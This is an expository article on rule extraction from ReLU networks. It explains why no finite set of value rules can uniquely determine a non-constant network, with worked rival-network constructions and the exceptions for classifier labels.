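# Can a finite set of extracted rules fully determine a non-constant ReLU network?

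## ReLU networks, linear regions and extracted rules

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network is a neural network whose internal units each take a weighted sum of their inputs and replace it with zero if it is negative. The network computes a continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces. With one input, the function's graph is a line with finitely many bends, and with two inputs, it is a surface made of flat facets.

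Rule extraction is the attempt to restate a trained network as a list of if-then rules that people can read. Whether a finite list can describe a ReLU network completely depends on what the "then" part of a rule may contain. A value rule only confines the output to a fixed set of values, as in "if x is between 1 and 2, the output is between 0 and 3". Wurm proved in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) that no finite list of value rules can single out a ReLU network unless the network computes a constant function. An affine rule gives a linear formula for the output, as in "if x is between 1 and 2, the output is 3x − 1". A finite list of affine rules always suffices, because the network's function has only finitely many linear pieces.

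### From one unit to a piecewise linear function

A hidden unit has a weight vector w, with one weight for each input, and a bias b. For an input vector x, it computes z = w·x + b and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The unit is on and outputs z when z is positive, and is otherwise off and outputs 0. In both cases, the output is d·(w·x + b), where d is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off.

A hidden layer has several such units side by side. Stack their weights as the rows of a matrix W1 and their biases in a vector b1, and put the numbers d on the diagonal of a matrix D that is zero everywhere else. The layer then outputs D·(W1·x + b1). The output layer takes weighted sums of these values and leaves out the max, so the whole network computes

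N(x) = W2·D·(W1·x + b1) + b2.

This looks linear in x, but D itself depends on x, because a large enough change of input switches some unit on or off. The activation pattern of an input is the list of which hidden units are on and which are off, and D is that list in matrix form. As long as the pattern stays the same, D is a constant matrix, and multiplying out gives

N(x) = (W2·D·W1)·x + (W2·D·b1 + b2),

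which is a constant matrix times x plus a constant vector. (Strictly speaking a function of this form is affine, and linear only if the constant vector is zero. Most writers on ReLU networks use "linear" for both.)

Deeper networks have the same form, with more matrices. With two hidden layers the formula is N(x) = W3·D2·(W2·D1·(W1·x + b1) + b2) + b3, which again reduces to a matrix times x plus a vector once D1 and D2 are fixed. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) write a network of any depth as a product of alternating weight and activation matrices, and they eliminate the separate biases by adding an extra input that always equals 1.

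Wurm uses the function ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)) as a building block. It is a small network with two units in the first layer and one in the second, and it clips its input to the range from 0 to 1. For x ≤ 0, all three units are off and the output is 0. For 0 < x ≤ 1, the first and third units are on, the second is off, and the output is x. For x > 1, all three are on and the output is x − (x − 1) = 1. Three units could have eight on-off patterns, but only three occur here. In general, s hidden units have at most 2^s patterns, so the number of linear formulas is finite.

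An activation region is the set of all inputs that share one activation pattern. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) defines it as the set of inputs for which the weighted sum is positive at every unit that is on and zero or negative at every unit that is off. Within one pattern, each of these sums is a linear function of x, so the region is an intersection of half-spaces. A half-space is everything on one side of a line, a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart. Activation regions never overlap, and together they fill the input space. Some are very thin, or even a single point.

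A linear region is a largest connected set of inputs on which the network follows one linear formula. This is one of six non-equivalent definitions that Stargalla and colleagues found in use. Unlike activation regions, linear regions depend only on the function, not on how the network computes it, and one linear region may contain several activation regions. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has three activation regions, because only its first unit is on for x > 0, only its second is on for x < 0, and both are off at x = 0. The output is x in all three, so the whole real line is one linear region.

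The simplest network with a bend computes ReLU(x) on the real line, using one hidden unit with weight 1 and bias 0 and an output that copies it. It has two activation regions, x ≤ 0 and x > 0, and two linear regions, x ≤ 0 with the formula 0 and x ≥ 0 with the formula x. The point 0 belongs to both linear regions, and the two formulas agree there. The formulas on the two sides of any boundary must agree on the boundary, because max(0, z) is continuous and weighted sums of continuous functions are continuous.

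Conversely, any continuous function with finitely many linear pieces can be computed by some ReLU network, a result that Stargalla and colleagues credit to Arora and co-workers. So to show that a second network fits a given list of rules, it is enough to draw a second bent line that fits them, without working out the weights.

### Rule extraction since the late 1980s

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the field to Gallant, who in the late 1980s built expert systems with a neural network as their knowledge base and wrote a routine that extracted simple logical rules from the network to explain its inferences. The motive has hardly changed since. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, held that trained networks might never reach their full potential without some way to explain their outputs. Around the same time, Towell and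 Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, worked on networks built from an expert's rules and refined by training. Their method converts the trained network back into rules that an expert can follow, and they tested it on problems from molecular biology.

Of the two broad strategies for extracting rules, decompositional methods work unit by unit. For each unit, they search for combinations of inputs whose weighted sum turns it on, write each combination as a rule, and then chain the rules of successive layers. The search takes a lot of computation because a unit with n binary inputs has up to 2^n combinations. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its outputs. The best known is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It queries the network and grows a decision tree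 from the outputs, with at most 15 internal nodes in their experiments. On four data sets, the tree matched its network's output on between 85.7% and 95.9% of the test examples.

El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) counted at least 81 distinct methods for feedforward networks alone in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*. Most of these methods assume discrete inputs and discrete outputs, typically classes, so users must first divide continuous quantities into intervals. This explains why the field usually uses value rules. A rule that ends in "then class 1" has a fixed conclusion, so there is no need to consider a formula in x.

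Andrews and colleagues proposed four criteria for grading extracted rules, and in 2004 Zhou described these criteria as the prevailing ones. Fidelity is the percentage of test examples that the rules and the network classify alike. Accuracy is the percentage that the rules classify correctly. Consistency means that rules extracted after different training sessions classify the test examples the same way. Comprehensibility is measured by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. El Mekkaoui and colleagues add completeness, the share of input examples that the rules cover.

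All of these except comprehensibility depend on a set of examples, which is weak evidence of what a network does on other inputs. For example, we can use ReLU(x) again and call an output above 0 "positive". On the test set −2, −1, 1 and 2, the rules "if x > 0.5, then positive" and "if x ≤ 0.5, then not positive" have 100% fidelity and completeness. But they are wrong for every input above 0 and up to 0.5.

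Zhou raised a different objection, that fidelity and accuracy can conflict. Where the network errs, a rule can either reproduce the error and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. He therefore separated two purposes. Someone who uses a network to obtain good, readable rules should pursue accuracy and ignore fidelity. Someone who wants to understand the network should pursue fidelity and ignore accuracy, and should treat a rule set more accurate than the network as a bad sign. Whether rules can determine a network is a question of the second kind in its strictest form, since it requires the rules to agree with the network on every possible input, regardless of accuracy.

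A few researchers did aim at statements about the network itself. Thrun devised validity interval analysis, which uses linear programming to propagate a rule's constraints through the layers and test whether the rule is compatible with the network. Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, proved their extraction method sound, meaning that it yields no false rules. Soundness does not show how much of the network's behaviour the rules capture together.

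Researchers still usually judge extracted rules by how well they agree with the network on data. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 132 extraction methods, defines extraction as requiring high fidelity on the domain of the original training task. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) extract rules from language models fine-tuned as text classifiers. They report average agreement on held-out texts of 76.7% for rules with a single variable and 88.8% for rules with 16. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) extracts rules from classifiers for the nodes of a graph and defines a rule's coverage as the fraction of test nodes on which it fires. On one benchmark, 31 rules reach an impressive 99.9% fidelity, but this measures agreement only on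 the test nodes.

*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) attributes an "irreducible fidelity gap" to the classic methods because they train a continuous model first and approximate it with symbols afterwards. The order of these steps does not seem to make the gap irreducible, since Monke and colleagues also start from a finished ReLU network and convert it into a decision tree that computes exactly the same function. Each leaf of their tree has a linear formula, whereas the classic methods use a class label.

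### Rules as statements about every input

Wurm's definitions do not depend on data. For a network N with n inputs and m outputs, a rule consists of a set S of possible inputs and a set T of possible outputs, and it applies to N if N(x) lies in T for every x in S. This includes every point of n-dimensional space that lies in S, whether or not anybody has collected it. The condition "x is in S" is the premise of the rule and "N(x) is in T" is its conclusion.

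He distinguishes three kinds of rule by how they describe these sets. The network N(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) can illustrate all of them.

- A propositional rule uses thresholds on single variables, joined by and, or and not. An example is "if x1 ≥ 1 and x2 ≥ 1, then N(x) ≥ 1".
- An oblique rule may use arbitrary half-spaces, so that one inequality can mix several variables: "if x1 + x2 ≥ 3, then N(x) ≥ 2".
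- An M-of-N rule counts how many conditions on a list hold, and requires at least, exactly or at most a certain number: "if at least two of the conditions x1 ≥ 1, x2 ≥ 1 and x1 + x2 ≥ 2 hold, then N(x) ≥ 1".

All three examples are true of this network. In the last one, any two of the conditions together imply x1 + x2 ≥ 2. Each kind includes the one before it, since a single-variable threshold is a special case of a half-space and an oblique premise is a list with one condition.

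Counting conditions can make a premise shorter, but it doesn't describe any new sets. Craven and Shavlik give an example in which at least two of the conditions a, not-b and c must hold, and expand it to "a and not-b, or a and c, or not-b and c". Any M-of-N premise can be expanded into an oblique one in this way, though the result can be enormous. For example, "at least 10 of 20" becomes 184,756 alternatives. All three kinds therefore describe semilinear sets, which are the sets that can be specified with finitely many linear inequalities joined by and, or and not.

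All three are also value rules, because T is the same set for every x in S. "If x ≥ 0, then N(x) = x" is not a value rule, because its conclusion changes with x. Wurm also covers one other type, the monotonicity rule, for example "raising x1 never lowers the output". Monotonicity rules are comparison rules, because they compare the outputs at two inputs, and they behave differently from value rules.

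In his set-up, output units apply an activation function just as hidden units do, whereas the networks above end in a plain weighted sum, N(x) = W2·D·(W1·x + b1) + b2. This difference can affect how much we can conclude from a rule. If the output passes through a ReLU, it is never negative, so the rule "N(x) ≤ 0" is enough to force N(x) = 0.

Wurm reverses the usual order of work by starting from a set of rules, without any particular network, and asking which networks obey them. The set is consistent if at least one network obeys all its rules, and contradictory otherwise. It is exhaustive if, for every input, at most one output accords with all the rules. A set with both properties fully determines the function and could replace the network. Wurm dropped the older terms for such properties, "fidelity" and "completeness", because in the literature they often concern agreement with training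 data. He kept the term "consistency" but dropped its older connection to repeated training sessions.

The two properties are independent of each other. His examples, for networks with one input and one output, show all four combinations:

| Rules | Consistent | Exhaustive | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 ⇒ N(x) = 0; x ≥ 0 ⇒ N(x) = 0 | yes | yes | Only the constant function 0 obeys both |
| x ≤ 0 ⇒ N(x) = 0 | yes | no | The constant 0 and ReLU(x) both obey it |
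| x ≤ 0 ⇒ N(x) = 0; x ≥ −1 ⇒ N(x) = 1 | no | yes | From −1 to 0 no output satisfies both rules; everywhere else exactly one output does |
| x ≤ 0 ⇒ N(x) = 0; −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 ⇒ N(x) = 1 | no | no | N(0) would have to be both 0 and 1, while N(2) may be anything |

In the two contradictory sets, the rules conflict at a particular input. A set can also be inconsistent without such a conflict. The rules "x ≤ 0 ⇒ N(x) = 0" and "x > 0 ⇒ N(x) = 1" permit exactly one output at every input, but no ReLU network satisfies both, because ReLU networks are continuous and the function these rules describe jumps at 0. To be consistent, a set of rules must be satisfied by a single continuous function.

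### Two readings of "exhaustive"

Continuity causes a subtler difficulty with the other property. Wurm's formal definition considers each input separately, but just before it he introduces the idea as the question of whether a unique function obeys all the rules. This is a different property, and his proof of the impossibility theorem relies on it. The proof assumes that no ReLU network computing a different function obeys the rules, then derives a contradiction by constructing one.

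The rule "if x ≠ 0, then N(x) = 0" is not exhaustive under the formal definition, because its premise fails at x = 0 and so it permits any output there. But ReLU networks are continuous, so a network that outputs 0 at every other input must also output 0 at x = 0. The constant function 0 is therefore the only function a ReLU network can compute that obeys the rule.

Wurm's formal definition applies to each input separately, so reading it more loosely does not close the gap. On the looser reading, only outputs of networks that obey the whole rule set would count as permitted. The fourth row of the table is evidence against this reading. The rule set there is contradictory, so no network obeys it, and the looser reading would make it exhaustive by default because it would permit no output at any input. Wurm lists it as not exhaustive because N(2) is unrestricted. It is therefore better to use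 two terms. A rule set is pointwise exhaustive if it permits at most one output at each input, and uniquely determining if exactly one function computable by a ReLU network obeys it.

A rule set that is consistent and pointwise exhaustive is also uniquely determining. Suppose two networks both obey such a set. At any input x, the set permits both of their outputs, but it permits at most one output, so the two are equal. Since x was arbitrary, the networks compute the same function. The converse fails, as the rule about x ≠ 0 shows. Uniquely determining is therefore the weaker requirement and the better target for an impossibility proof, because if no finite set of value rules can uniquely determine a non-constant ReLU network, then none can be consistent and pointwise exhaustive for one either.

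## Why rules about output values cannot fix a non-constant network

Wurm's impossibility result is the first part of Theorem 4 in his 2025 paper. Let R be a finite set of rules, each of them propositional, oblique or M-of-N, and suppose that R is consistent and exhaustive. Then every ReLU network that obeys R computes a constant function. (The second part of the theorem concerns comparison rules.)

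As the pair of rules for the constant 0 showed earlier, a finite set of rules about output values can determine a constant function. But no such set can determine even ReLU(x), which has only one hidden unit.

An entry in a data table, such as "at input 2, the output is 3", is a value rule whose premise holds at a single point. A finite table of these rules does not determine the function between its entries. A few rules with larger premises can cover the whole input space, but if the network's output varies over the region that a rule covers, the rule has to permit every output that occurs there and cannot tie any of them to a particular input.

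What follows from this observation depends on how we read "exhaustive". A short counting argument settles the pointwise reading. If "exhaustive" means that the rules uniquely determine the network, refuting it requires a second network that obeys the same rules but computes a different function. Wurm builds one by shifting the original network's inputs, and changing its outputs also works.

### Counting the permitted outputs

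Suppose R has k rules, with premises S1, …, Sk and conclusions T1, …, Tk. Each input x has a list of k yes-or-no entries showing which premises hold. The output at x must lie in every Ti whose premise Si holds. Since no Ti depends on x, two inputs with the same list have the same permitted outputs. There are at most 2^k lists, so the rules can distinguish at most 2^k classes of input.

Now suppose that R is pointwise exhaustive and that N obeys it. Each class then has at most one permitted output, and N must give that output at every input in the class. N therefore takes at most 2^k different values. (The true maximum is 2^k − 1, because an input that satisfies no premise could have any output at all.)

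A continuous function N on the whole input space that takes only finitely many values is constant. Suppose N(p) and N(q) differ for two inputs p and q. Then at least one output coordinate differs, say with value 0 at p and 1 at q. This coordinate changes continuously along the straight line from p to q, so by the intermediate value theorem it takes every value between 0 and 1. N then takes infinitely many values, which contradicts the assumption that it takes only finitely many. So N is constant, which proves the theorem for the pointwise reading.

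The following three rules are true of N(x) = ReLU(x), and they will serve as the running example:

- if x ≤ 0, then N(x) = 0
- if 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, then 0 ≤ N(x) ≤ 1
- if x ≥ 1, then N(x) ≥ 1

Three premises could produce eight classes of input, but only five occur:

| Inputs | Premises that hold | Permitted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| x < 0 | x ≤ 0 | 0 |
| x = 0 | x ≤ 0; 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0 |
| 0 < x < 1 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | anything from 0 to 1 |
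| x = 1 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1; x ≥ 1 | 1 |
| x > 1 | x ≥ 1 | 1 or more |

These rules determine the output for x ≤ 0 and at x = 1, and allow a range of outputs everywhere else. More rules could split the classes further, but a finite list always yields finitely many classes. Since ReLU(x) takes infinitely many values, some class must keep more than one permitted output.

The counting argument allows the premises and conclusions to be any sets and N to be any continuous function. Its weakness is that it shows only that the rules permit several outputs at some inputs, without producing a second network.

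A rule set can permit more than one output at half of all inputs and still determine a unique continuous function. Take the two rules "for every x, N(x) is 0 or 1" and "if x ≤ 0, then N(x) = 0". The rules permit both 0 and 1 at every positive input, but the only continuous function that obeys them is the constant 0, because a continuous function that starts at 0 cannot reach 1 without passing through forbidden values. The function in this example is constant. To show that the same thing never happens with a non-constant network, we have to construct a different network that obeys the same rules.

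### Shifting the inputs inside a small box

Wurm starts with a non-constant ReLU network N that satisfies a finite set of value rules. He changes N inside one small box, by so little that wherever a rule's premise held before, the output is still one the rule permits.

The proof first shows that a non-constant N has a non-zero slope on some activation region of positive volume (length with one input, area with two). If N had zero slope on every such region, it would be constant on each, and because there are finitely many regions, it would take finitely many values on them. The regions without volume add no new values, because N is continuous and every point in them has points of the other regions arbitrarily close by. N would then take finitely many values in all, and by the argument above it would be constant.

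Next, we shrink this region until no premise changes its truth value inside it. The k premises divide the region into at most 2^k pieces, one for each combination of true and false premises, and at least one piece has positive volume. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that activation regions are convex for piecewise linear activations in general. Since the region is convex and each semilinear premise describes a finite union of convex sets, each piece is also a finite union of convex sets. In a piece with positive volume, at least one of these convex sets has positive volume, so it contains a small box with equal sides parallel to the axes. Inside the box, each premise is true everywhere or false everywhere, and N follows a single linear formula with a non-zero slope.

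To simplify the notation, Wurm rescales the box to the unit cube, where every coordinate runs from 0 to 1, and numbers the inputs so that N changes in the direction of x1. For a point x in the cube, let d(x) be the distance to the nearest face, which is the smallest of x1, 1 − x1, x2, 1 − x2 and so on. The map f moves each point x in the cube by half of d(x) in the direction of x1 and leaves every point outside the cube where it is. The rival network N' applies f and then N, so N'(x) = N(f(x)).

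A moved point stays in the cube because x1 increases by d(x)/2, which is at most (1 − x1)/2. Points on the boundary have d(x) = 0 and do not move, so f is continuous. The centre of the cube, (1/2, 1/2, …, 1/2), is at distance 1/2 from the nearest face, so it moves by 1/4 to (3/4, 1/2, …, 1/2). N is linear in the cube and changes with x1, so it has different values at these two points. N' and N therefore differ at the centre.

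We still need to check that N' obeys the rules. Outside the cube it does, because N' equals N there. Take a point x inside the cube and a rule "if x is in S, then N(x) is in T" whose premise holds at x. The premise then holds throughout the cube, including at f(x). Since N obeys the rule, N(f(x)) is in T. N'(x) equals N(f(x)), so N' obeys the rule at x. This last step works only because T is the same set at x as at f(x).

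In the running example, N(x) = ReLU(x) has slope 1 between 0 and 1, so we can use the interval from 0 to 1 as the box. For x up to 0.5, the nearest end is 0 and f(x) = x + x/2 = 1.5x. From 0.5 to 1, the nearest end is 1 and f(x) = x + (1 − x)/2 = 0.5x + 0.5. The rival therefore has slope 0 up to 0, slope 1.5 from 0 to 0.5, slope 0.5 from 0.5 to 1, and slope 1 from there on. Adding up the changes of slope gives

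N'(x) = 1.5·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.5·ReLU(x − 1).

All three rules hold for this function. It is 0 for x ≤ 0, it rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and for x ≥ 1 it equals 1.5x − (x − 0.5) + 0.5(x − 1) = x. But N'(0.5) = 0.75 and ReLU(0.5) = 0.5.

Unlike in Wurm's construction, the premises in this example are not constant on the whole box. The premise "x ≤ 0" holds at the end 0 of the interval but not inside it, and "x ≥ 1" holds only at the end 1. The example still works because the ends do not move and the half-distance shift keeps interior points in the interior, so the premises only need to be constant there.

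Wurm's text moves each point by half its distance to the boundary, but his printed formula for f omits the factor of one half, so it moves each point the full distance. His proof still works, because the full shift keeps the cube within itself and moves the centre to the face x1 = 1, where N again has a different value. For ReLU(x) on the interval from 0 to 1, the full shift would give a rival function that rises to 1 at x = 0.5, stays there until x = 1, and also obeys the three rules. The factor matters only when the premises are constant in the interior but not on the whole cube. For example, ReLU(x) satisfies "if 0 < x < 1, then 0 < N(x) < 1", but the full shift would break this rule because it sends 0.5 to 1.

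With two inputs, the distance to the boundary is the smallest of four numbers. Take N(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) again, with the three rules used earlier to illustrate the rule languages. The propositional and M-of-N rules have the conclusion N(x) ≥ 1, and the oblique rule has the conclusion N(x) ≥ 2.

A suitable box is the square in which both inputs run from 1 to 1.4. The propositional and M-of-N premises hold everywhere in it, since both inputs are at least 1. The oblique premise, x1 + x2 ≥ 3, holds nowhere in it, since the inputs add up to at most 2.8. The centre (1.2, 1.2) lies 0.2 from the nearest side, so f moves it by 0.1 to (1.3, 1.2), and the rival outputs 1.5 at the centre instead of N's 1.4. Every value the rival outputs in the square is between 1 and 1.8 and is also produced by N somewhere in the square, so all three rules still hold.

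### The rival is a ReLU network

The construction would prove nothing if no ReLU network could compute N'. The shift consists of simple parts, however. The smaller of two numbers a and b is a − ReLU(a − b), and repeating this gives the minimum of any list. Outside the cube, at least one of the numbers x1, 1 − x1, x2, 1 − x2, … is negative, so applying ReLU to their minimum gives d(x) inside the cube and 0 outside. The shift is then

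f(x) = x + ½·ReLU(min(x1, 1 − x1, …, xn, 1 − xn))·e1,

where e1 is the vector with 1 in the first place and 0 elsewhere. To carry x itself through a hidden layer, a network can use ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x.

Either of two general results shows that N' is a ReLU network if N is. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (Arora, Basu and colleagues, 2016) shows that ReLU networks can compute the sums, compositions, maxima and minima of functions that ReLU networks compute. The network for a composition has as many hidden layers and hidden units as the two original networks combined. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that compositions and linear combinations of continuous piecewise linear functions are also continuous and piecewise linear, so ReLU networks can compute them.

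The rival network can be small. Arora and colleagues prove that a network with one input and one hidden layer needs at least p − 1 hidden units to compute a function with p linear pieces, and that p units are enough. The rival to ReLU(x) has four pieces, and the formula above computes it with the minimum of three units.

The rival network need not be deep either. For n inputs, the construction of Arora and colleagues uses at most log2(n + 1) hidden layers, rounded up, or 10 layers for 1,000 inputs. *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) later proved that two hidden layers are enough for every continuous piecewise linear function, whatever the number of inputs. If the function's pieces have rational coefficients, the weights can be rational too. Wurm considers networks with rational weights, and if N's pieces have rational coefficients, choosing a box with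 rational corners ensures that the rival's do too. So a rule-writer cannot exclude the rivals by allowing only networks with two hidden layers, or only rational weights.

Wurm's output nodes also apply ReLU, a convention he keeps in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026). This doesn't affect the argument, because the rival N(f(x)) applies all of N, including its last layer, to a shifted input, so it ends in a ReLU whenever N does.

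### More rules do not help

Finer rules can bound the error, which is useful, but no finite number of them leaves only one function. Suppose we cut the interval from 0 to 1 into a hundred slices and state for each that the output lies in the same range as the input: if 0.50 ≤ x ≤ 0.51, then 0.50 ≤ N(x) ≤ 0.51, and so on. ReLU(x) obeys all of these rules. The box now has to fit within one slice, and the shift at its centre is at most a quarter of its width. In the slice from 0.50 to 0.51, the rival therefore outputs 0.5075 at x = 0.505. It still differs from ReLU(x), but by 0.0025 instead of 0.25.

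The box in Wurm's construction can be as small as we like, and we can place it in any ball of inputs on which N is not constant, since every such ball contains a region where N has a non-zero slope. So for every such ball there is a rival that differs from N only inside it. Value rules can fix a network's outputs across a whole ball only where the network is constant, as the first rule of the running example does for x ≤ 0. Elsewhere they can fix the output at isolated inputs, such as x = 1, or along thin sets, such as a line in the plane.

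The proof requires only that there be a box on which each premise is constant, meaning true throughout or false throughout. This holds for all three of Wurm's rule languages. It fails for a premise such as "x is irrational", because every interval contains both rational and irrational numbers. The conclusions can be any sets, since the rival uses only outputs that N already produces in the same box.

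### Changing the outputs instead

We can also leave the inputs alone and change the outputs. The rival is then g(N(x)), where the function g changes at least one output of N but never moves an output into or out of the set of values that a rule's conclusion allows.

When the network has a single output, the conclusions of a finite rule set involve only finitely many thresholds. In the running example these are 0 and 1, from the conditions N(x) = 0, 0 ≤ N(x) ≤ 1 and N(x) ≥ 1. The thresholds divide the number line into gaps, and each conclusion is a union of thresholds and whole gaps. Whether an output satisfies a conclusion therefore depends only on which threshold it equals or which gap it falls into. So if a function g fixes every threshold and maps every gap into itself, applying g to the network's output cannot break any rule.

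Since N is continuous and not constant, it takes infinitely many values, as the counting argument showed. There are only finitely many thresholds, so N takes some value v that is not a threshold. Choose numbers p and q on either side of v such that no threshold lies strictly between them, and let

g(y) = y + ½·ReLU(min(y − p, q − y)).

The function g is the shift from Wurm's proof, in one dimension and applied to the output. It has slope 1.5 on the first half of the interval from p to q, slope 0.5 on the second half, and slope 1 elsewhere, so it is increasing. It leaves values outside the interval unchanged and moves every value inside it up, but not as far as q. In particular, g(v) is larger than v.

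The rival is the function g(N(x)). If the premise of a rule holds at x, then N(x) lies in the rule's conclusion T, because N satisfies the rule. Since g keeps every value in its gap, g(N(x)) also lies in T. So the rival satisfies every rule, and it differs from N wherever N takes the value v. The rival is also a ReLU network, because g has four linear pieces and, by the result of Arora and colleagues for functions of one variable, appending one hidden layer with four units to N is enough to compute it.

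With p = 0 and q = 1, this construction turns ReLU(x) into 1.5·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.5·ReLU(x − 1), the same rival as before. The two constructions agree here only because input and output are equal between 0 and 1, and in general they give different rivals. For the network ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) with the three rules above, the thresholds are 1 and 2. With p = 1 and q = 2, the construction changes the output 1.5 to 1.75 and alters the network on the whole infinite strip where x1 + x2 lies between 2 and 3, whereas the input shift altered it only in a small square.

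The proof works for any premise, even one that describes a fractal or a set that nobody knows how to compute. For example, the rules "if x is irrational, then N(x) ≠ 1" and "if x is rational, then N(x) ≥ 0" are both true of ReLU(x). Wurm's construction needs a box, and neither premise contains one, but the thresholds are again 0 and 1, and the same g works. At irrational inputs between 0 and 1, the new output is still below 1. At irrational inputs above 1, the output is unchanged, so it still differs from 1. No output becomes negative, so the second rule also still holds.

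Networks with several outputs need more care, because a conclusion can link the outputs to one another. Consider a network with one input and two outputs y1 and y2, given by y1 = ReLU(x) and y2 = 1 − ReLU(x), with these rules:

- for every x, y1 + y2 = 1 and y1 ≥ 0
- if x ≤ 0, then y1 = 0

If we raise y1 alone, however slightly, the sum is no longer 1. To keep the sum at 1, we have to lower y2 by the same amount, so the pair (y1, y2) can move only along the line y1 + y2 = 1.

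In the general proof, the conclusions consist of finitely many half-spaces joined by and, or and not. The boundaries of these half-spaces are hyperplanes in the output space, which are lines if there are two outputs and planes if there are three. Together they form an arrangement of hyperplanes, which divides the output space into faces. Two points belong to the same face if, for every hyperplane, both lie on it or both lie on the same side of it. With lines in a plane, the faces are the open areas between the lines, the stretches of line between crossings, and the crossing points. Each conclusion is a union of faces, so it is enough to find a g that keeps every point in its face and moves at least one output of N.

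There are finitely many faces, and N takes infinitely many values. So N must take some value v in a face that contains more than a single point. From v we can move a little way along the face in some direction u, and this u is parallel to every hyperplane that passes through v. Now choose a small distance r and a small positive number c, and let

g(y) = y + c·b(y)·u, with b(y) = ReLU(1 − max(|y1 − v1|, …, |ym − vm|)/r).

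The tent function b equals 1 at v and falls to 0 at distance r, where distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. So g moves v to v + c·u, moves nearby outputs in the same direction by smaller amounts, and leaves all others in place.

The map g keeps every output in its original face. Every hyperplane through v is parallel to u, so an output that moves in the direction u stays on the same side of it, or stays on it if it started there. Every other hyperplane lies at a positive distance from v. There are only finitely many of these, so we can choose r and c small enough that no moving output reaches any of them. A ReLU network can compute the tent, which uses only absolute values, a maximum and a ReLU, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). So g(N(x)) is also a ReLU network that obeys all the rules, but it computes a different function from N.

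In the example, the lines are y1 + y2 = 1 and y1 = 0, which cross at (0, 1). At x = 1 the network's output is (1, 0), which lies on the first line but not on the second, so u = (1, −1) is a suitable direction. With r = 0.5 and c = 0.25, the rival network's output at x = 1 is (1.25, −0.25). Its outputs still add up to 1 at every input, and they match the original network's outputs whenever x ≤ 0.5 or x ≥ 1.5.

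Under Wurm's convention, where output nodes also apply ReLU, the rival must not have negative outputs. We can ensure this by adding the hyperplanes yi = 0 to the list of hyperplanes (or, with one output, adding 0 to the list of thresholds). Then g cannot change the sign of any output, and a final ReLU has no effect. The original network in the example above has negative outputs, so it does not count as a ReLU network under this convention.

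Changing the outputs works with any premises, but the conclusions must consist of finitely many half-spaces. Shifting the inputs works with any conclusions but requires tame premises. Wurm's three rule languages satisfy both requirements. If the premises and conclusions are both arbitrary sets, neither construction is guaranteed to work.

### Continuity and conclusions that do not mention the input

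The theorem does not depend on a network having many activation patterns. ReLU(x) has only two, and no finite set of value rules determines it. Wurm's proof does use activation patterns, to find a region where N is linear, so that the shifted input is certain to produce a different output. The counting argument and the output-changing proof do not use them, and both apply to any other non-constant continuous function, provided that the rivals may be continuous functions too.

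All three arguments use continuity. A continuous network with two different outputs also takes every value between them, so it has infinitely many output values, too many for finitely many classes of input to distinguish. The theorem does not hold without continuity, since two value rules completely describe the earlier function that jumps from 0 to 1.

These arguments also use the fact that a rule's conclusion is the same set for every input that satisfies its premise. Because of this, inputs that satisfy the same premises have the same permitted outputs, a rule that holds at f(x) carries over to x, and we can safely move an output within its gap without checking which input produced it. If we replace the second rule of the running example with "if 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, then N(x) = x", each of these steps fails. At x = 0.5 the new rule permits only the output 0.5, so the rival, which outputs 0.75 there,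 violates it.

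## When a finite set of value rules does succeed

The theorem assumes that the output is continuous, that every real input counts, that the rival network may have any size, and that finitely many linear inequalities describe the rules. If we drop any one of these assumptions, a finite set of value rules can sometimes determine a non-constant network. Rules about class labels can be exact and useful, but the rules that succeed once we allow arbitrary sets are uninformative.

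### Class labels instead of scores

A classifier computes one score per class and reports the class with the highest score. A very simple example is the network N(x1, x2) = (x1, x2), which passes on its two inputs as the scores of class 1 and class 2. Three oblique rules settle which class wins:

- if x1 > x2, then the label is class 1
- if x1 < x2, then the label is class 2
- if x1 = x2, then the two classes tie

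The rules leave exactly one possible answer at every input. A tie is a separate outcome here because Wurm defines a classifying network to output a 1 for every class with the highest score, including tied classes. In his 2026 paper on security properties, he instead breaks ties in favour of the lower-numbered class, and with that convention two rules would be enough.

The theorem does not apply to the label because the label is not continuous. It jumps at the diagonal x1 = x2, so it can take finitely many values without being constant. As in the earlier proof, shifting the inputs inside a small box still changes the scores. But if no premise changes its truth value in the box, every input there has the same label.

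The same three rules do not determine the scores. The networks (2·x1, 2·x2), (x1 + 5, x2 + 5) and (ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1)) all obey the rules. This matters to anyone who reads the scores as degrees of confidence. Classifiers often convert scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends on the differences between scores. At the input (1.01, 1), the original network gives class 1 a probability of about 50%, while the network (100·x1, 100·x2), which also obeys the rules, gives it about 73%.

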